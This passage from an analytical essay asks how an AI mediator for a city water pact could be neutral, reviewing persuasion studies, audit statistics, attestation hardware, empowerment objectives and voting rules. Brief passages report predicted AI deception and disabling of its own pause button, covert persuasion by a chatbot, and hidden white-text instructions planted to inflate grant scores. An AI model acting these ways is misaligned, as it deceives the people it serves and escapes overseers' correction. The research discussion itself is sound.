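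Outside such experiments, the effect may be far smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

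Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

A water mediator falls between these two cases. It might never argue openly for a side, much like the covert chatbot. But people ask an ordinary chatbot about recipes and homework, and may seldom mention economic policy. They would go to the mediator specifically to discuss the pact, so its lean could affect every conversation. No experiment has yet measured the effect of a slightly slanted mediator on people who have to reach a decision, and the effect in the city could be well above 1 point.

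Even a shift of 1 percentage point would be 10,000 people in a city of a million. If 49.5 per cent of residents would otherwise have voted for the pact, it would pass with 50.5 per cent.

Opinions also drift back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about political views in general, since people have time to hear other arguments. It is less reassuring about a pact, because the effect has to last only until residents sign, and the terms may bind them for years after they change their minds again.

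### One case in a hundred

Even a tiny lean matters at scale. Suppose many cities use the same AI system to settle 10 million disputes between farms and households, all close enough that an even-handed system would find for each side half the time. If the farms win 51 of every 100 instead of 50, 100,000 cases end differently, and no single household could tell that its case was one of them.

An auditor would need a lot of cases to notice. The usual formula for the number required is

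n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 19,600

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real lean. The two 0.5s are each side's chance of winning without a lean, and 0.01 is the size of the lean. Detecting a lean half as large would take four times as many cases. A city with 1,000 close disputes a year would have only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the 0.01 lean from one year's results, and would need nearly 20 years of records to reach 80 per cent. The company has less reason to check, although it could detect the lean much sooner by pooling cases from every city.

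The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the farms should win exactly half. In real disputes, the farms might win 51 per cent because they had slightly better cases. The auditor can avoid this problem by running each case twice and swapping which party is the farm. If the farm label decides 2 cases in 100, always in the farms' favour, and the system is otherwise perfectly consistent, the farms will win 51 per cent of the runs. The auditor would then need about 400 pairs of runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean, and more if the system's answers were inconsistent. Swapping labels would miss a lean towards something that farms tend to have, such as lawyers who write well.

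Human mediators have leans too, often larger ones, but these partly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people handle 10,000 of the disputes each, and each person has a 1-point lean in a random direction, some towards farms and others towards households. The typical net effect is about 3,000 cases instead of 100,000. Biases that most mediators share don't cancel out. If nearly all of them organise the session around the first speaker's story, the side that usually speaks first will gain across the whole system.

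Leanings that cancel out across many mediators still affect individual disputes. A household whose mediator has a 10-point lean towards farms isn't helped by a mediator across town who leans the other way, and would probably prefer an AI with a 1-point lean. The case against the AI is strongest when many disputes together determine a larger outcome, such as how a region's water is divided.

Using several AI systems would help only if their leans differed, and they might not, since Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities in large models. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to persuasive AI doesn't solve the problem of control, because suppliers can still decide which positions their models argue for. Unlike a profession of human mediators, a supplier can correct a known lean in all 10 million cases with one update. The next update could introduce a different lean just as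 quickly, so the council would have to repeat its tests for every new version.

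## Ways to approximate neutrality and what each leaves undecided

Tests can show the council which way a mediator leans, but not what an even-handed mediator would do instead. Researchers have proposed several standards and designs for even-handed mediation. Each leaves some decisions about the water pact open, and the people who make those decisions may have more influence than the mediator.

### Equal approval from each side

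*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. When an AI answers a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should approve of the answer, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their view among others, even if they disagree with the answer.

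Stray argues that a mediator would have to hide good arguments and true facts to avoid ever changing anyone's mind, even though such a mediator might seem more neutral. If learning how much water leaks from the mains would change residents' views of the pact, this mediator would do best not to tell them.

Suppose the mediator writes four summaries of the water dispute, and the council asks samples of farmers and other residents whether each summary includes their view fairly.

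| Summary | Farmers who say yes | Other residents who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 39% | 39% |

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an exact rule in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. It rejects any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other, then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the sides. Here that is summary 2.

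If the mediator had only summaries 1 and 3, the rule would pick 3. In a population of 2,000 farmers and 998,000 other residents, 20 more farmers would feel fairly included than with summary 1, but 289,420 fewer other residents would. If the mediator had only summaries 1 and 4, the rule would pick 1 despite the gap, because 1 does better with both sides. Stray and colleagues expect that a better text will usually exist in such cases, since a writer can vary the wording endlessly, but a mediator that tests only a few drafts may not find it.

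They tried the standard on 20 divisive American policy issues by having 7,434 people rate AI answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). Answers with a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and just under 0.5 with the other. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, the balanced one met the standard best on 12 of the 20 issues.

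People therefore gave up fairly little by sharing a text with their opponents, although the loss was much larger for conservatives on abortion. This is encouraging for a mediator that writes summaries. But an answer can give each side a paragraph without settling anything, while a clause in the pact has to give one figure for the farms' cut.

The result also depends on which groups count as sides. If the council compared people east and west of the river, and equal numbers of farmers lived on each bank, summary 1 would get about 70 per cent approval on each bank and beat the other three. Stray would count positions that many people hold, or perhaps those with consequences for many people, and suspects that only three to five groups may be practical.

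Stray and colleagues suggest using data on people's opinions to identify the sides, but the method they suggest guarantees a place only to large like-minded groups. The farmers and the people with contaminated wells would be too few to rely on that guarantee, as with Fish and colleagues' five statements, so the council would have to include them deliberately.

Critics of formal equality say that treating unequal sides alike preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would. The water dispute doesn't fit this pattern, because the farmers are a tiny minority but hold the valuable contracts. Stray and colleagues add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful, and that starting from symmetry avoids an endless argument. That seems a sensible default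 for a chatbot that has to answer millions of unforeseen questions, but it is less compelling for a council that has one dispute and time to study it.

### Eight partial substitutes

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that no AI can be completely neutral about politics. A moderate answer is a political position too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. The paper acknowledges that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible, such as not justifying a decision by claiming that one way of life is better than others, which is close to neutrality in aim. It follows Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and describes eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question "Should the city cancel the farms' contracts?"

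| Technique | What the mediator would do | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Which questions are too political |
| Avoidance | Say when the contracts were signed, but not whether to cancel them | Which related facts to mention |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Answer, and label the answer's slant | How to measure slant |
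| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same answer | What that answer is |
| Reflective neutrality | Match each person's own views | Whether to show people other views |
| System transparency | Publish its general leanings | Which leanings to test for |
| Neutrality through diversity | Be one of several mediators with different leanings | Which mediators may take part |

Uniform and reflective neutrality require opposite behaviour. A chatbot that helps somebody work out their own opinions could reasonably reflect those opinions, but a mediator for a water agreement between farmers and households shouldn't, because both groups need the same account of the draft they sign.

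Choosing a technique for each question also requires judgement. Before testing several models, Fisher and colleagues decided which technique suited each kind of question. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints on 69 per cent of them. This was a mistake only if those rights aren't open to debate. The farms' contracts raise the same difficulty, because the farmers see them as settled law and the households see them as the main thing to discuss.

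For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on it.

### A mediator in sealed hardware

Hardware can reduce how much the parties must take on trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's processor. It encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside.

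Before a farm sends figures to a mediator running on a secure chip, it can ask for proof of what code is running, a process called remote attestation. The farm sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code, and signs the hash and the random number with a secret key protected by the hardware. A valid signature shows that the expected code is on a genuine chip and that nobody has replayed an old proof.

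*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model in such an environment could act as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the system keeps nothing afterwards. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth, so the model may answer only "first" or "second". Cryptographic methods can already solve that problem without a model, but they are far too slow for a task like reading a factory's accounts to see whether the factory could accept a farm's offer.

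In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype and found that sealed hardware wasn't enough, because a model can still reveal secrets in its answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information.

Such hardware would also let AI agents credibly promise to forget information, whereas a human negotiator couldn't prove that they had forgotten it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows that this can make bargaining more efficient, because parties can share information without fearing its later use. A factory could tell the farms' agent the least water it can run on, knowing that the agent would forget the figure if the talks failed.

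*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. Each assessment produces a signed record that identifies the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model and scoring rules, and the result. The system also flags hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to give full marks. An appeal board could use the record to confirm that nobody had switched the model or altered the application, but Bicakci stresses that the record can't show whether the score was fair.

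An AI that wrongly gave farms 51 of every 100 close disputes would pass attestation every time. Forethought wanted adjudicators to be "verifiably neutral", and sealed hardware provides only part of that verification, but it does make audits more useful. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself in such hardware, so that outsiders can verify the results without seeing a company's private model. If the live mediator then shows the same fingerprint, the council knows it is the version that passed.

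The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by observing timing and patterns of memory use. The larger problem for neutrality is that someone still has to choose the model and prompt. Shumailov and colleagues say that all the parties should ideally agree on both. Three companies could do that, but a million residents would first need a way to decide.

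### A goal of increasing people's power

A mediator could also have an explicit goal that takes no side among people's own goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to guess what anybody actually wants. For each person *h* and each goal *g* that the person might have, it estimates the probability V<sub>h</sub>(g) that the person would achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is

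W<sub>h</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> X<sub>h</sub>, where X<sub>h</sub> = Σ<sub>g</sub> V<sub>h</sub>(g)<sup>ζ</sup>

A resident who could certainly achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits. The exponent ζ represents a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2, so two certain options give X<sub>h</sub> = 2, while four options that each work half the time give 4 × ¼ = 1.

They combine everyone's power at a given moment with the formula

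U = −(Σ<sub>h</sub> X<sub>h</sub><sup>−ξ</sup>)<sup>η</sup>

The AI tries to make U high over the long run. A larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power, and a larger η makes the AI less willing to trade power now for power later. With ξ at 1, the AI won't cut one person's options from two to one, no matter how many options this gives someone who already has two.

Suppose two versions of the pact would leave a farmer and a household with these numbers of reliable options:

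| | Farmer | Household | Σ X<sup>−ξ</sup> with ξ = 1 | Σ X<sup>−ξ</sup> with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 16 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Version B | 4 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

A smaller sum means a higher U, so the AI prefers version A when ξ is 1 and version B when ξ is 2. Heitzig and Potham say ξ should be at least 1, and both values meet that condition. An engineer could therefore change ξ, a number few residents would recognise as political, and so decide whether the farmer loses 12 options.

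*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised formula largely from named principles, including treating all goals alike, treating all people alike, and counting a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. This makes the judgements behind the formula much easier to inspect, because a critic can say which principle to reject.

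The designers also make judgements when they list the possible goals. Suppose they count watering a garden on each day of the week as seven goals, but keeping an orchard alive as one. A gardener who can choose any day then has 2.8 bits, while a grower who can keep the orchard alive but achieve no other goal has zero. The designers also choose whom the formula counts, so they could leave out the town downstream.

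Heitzig and Potham predict some worrying side effects. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another when this would raise total power. In the city, it might tell each district that the others had already agreed to save water. It might also disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful. In their experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it didn't know. It did so in all five training runs, but the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the formula shares power between people.

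A council that chose this design would be giving up goal-freedom in the hope of getting neutrality.

### An advocate for every resident

Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce people's dependence on any powerful go-between. Each person would have an "agent advocate" that acts only for them and runs on their own device or a private encrypted server. Like Krier's bargaining agents, these advocates would be openly partial. In the water talks, they could read the mediator's drafts and warn their users about unfavourable clauses. To make such agents widely available, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and independent models, and for rules that stop platforms from blocking them.

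Richer people may have better agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Kapoor and colleagues mention that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. This would protect a household from the farmers' association's expensive agent, but it would also stop the two from negotiating. The council could instead fund an allowance of computing power, as Krier suggests. But $5 for every resident would cost $5 million, and an association with $100,000 to spend would still have 20,000 times one resident's allowance.

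Advocates may also harm people who aren't part of a deal. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes around a grid. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The assistant's training left out the bystander's interests but didn't reward harming the bystander. A farm's advocate could similarly buy up water that a village outside the talks depends on.

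Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses that would secure deals between agents and watch for harm to others. They expect each clearinghouse's narrow job to keep it from becoming a powerful new platform. In the water talks, however, that job would include deciding whose losses are serious enough to block a deal, which is much of why the council wanted a neutral mediator. A million advocates also form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all negotiate with one another. Some shared procedure still has to turn their proposals into a single pact.

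### Letting residents choose the rule

Residents could vote on that procedure themselves, including how to count rankings, how to treat people who don't reply, and which groups count as sides. The losers would have more reason to accept the result than if the company's engineers had made these choices. But the residents would also need a rule for that vote.

The nine delegates' rankings of three drafts of the pact show why this is a problem. Draft A won under plurality, C under instant runoff, and B under pairwise majority. Suppose the delegates now vote on which rule to use, and each ranks the rules by how much they like the resulting draft.

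| Rule for choosing the rule | Rule that wins | Resulting draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Plurality, with 4 first choices against 3 and 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | Instant runoff, 5–4 in the final round | C |
| Pairwise majority | Pairwise majority, 5–4 and 6–3 | B |

Each rule wins when the delegates use it to choose among the rules. Another vote on how to make that choice would repeat the same dispute, and so would every vote after it. The delegates can escape this regress only by starting from a rule they accept for some other reason.

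They could choose the rule before anyone writes a draft, when it is harder to predict whom each rule will help. This works only partly, because the farmers already know that other residents outnumber them 499 to one. The city could also start from its elected council, which has the legal authority to decide. That isn't neutral, since the town downstream has no vote and existing institutions suit some residents better than others. But the council's authority is at least public, and residents can vote its members out.

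Appeals and audits make it easier to correct a bad starting choice. If a resident says the mediator read an altered version of her submission, an attested record like Bicakci's could settle the matter, but people would still have to judge whether the mediator gave her submission enough weight. Auditors also have to choose which groups to compare, and may miss unfairness to a group they didn't think of.

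The freedom to leave protects people from a bad chatbot better than it protects them from a bad agreement. In the water talks, it would mostly help the farms, because their contracts leave them better off than the other parties if the talks fail.

Competition between mediators could give each company a reason to fix its mistakes. But Fisher and colleagues note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, so rivals might compete by flattering the farms or the households. Stray also doubts that offering different AI systems to different communities is enough, because it steers people into comfortable filter bubbles. If the farms and the households each hired their own mediator, those mediators would still have to agree on one pact.

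### The farms' contracts under each proposal

The proposals differ most clearly in how they would treat the old contracts:

| Proposal | Likely effect on the contracts | Who has the most say |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum equal approval | The summary presents the case for and against them | Whoever defines the sides |
| Refusal or avoidance | They stay in force by default | Whoever decides that the question is too political |
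| Attested mediator | Depends on the model and prompt | Whoever approves the model and prompt |
| Human-power objective | Farms probably give up some water to people with fewer options | Whoever sets ξ and lists the goals |
| Agent advocates | They stay in force unless others buy the farms out | Existing law, and whoever pays for the agents |
| Rule chosen by residents | A majority could cancel them, but a farmers' veto would protect them | Whoever sets the first voting rule |

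The council could combine several of these, using equal approval to test the summaries that residents read, sealed hardware for figures that farms and factories won't disclose, and publicly funded advocates for residents who would struggle to make their own case. Before it writes the mediator's instructions, it would still have to decide whether the contracts are open to negotiation. If the instructions don't mention the contracts, the mediator's first draft will probably settle the question by keeping them or leaving them out.
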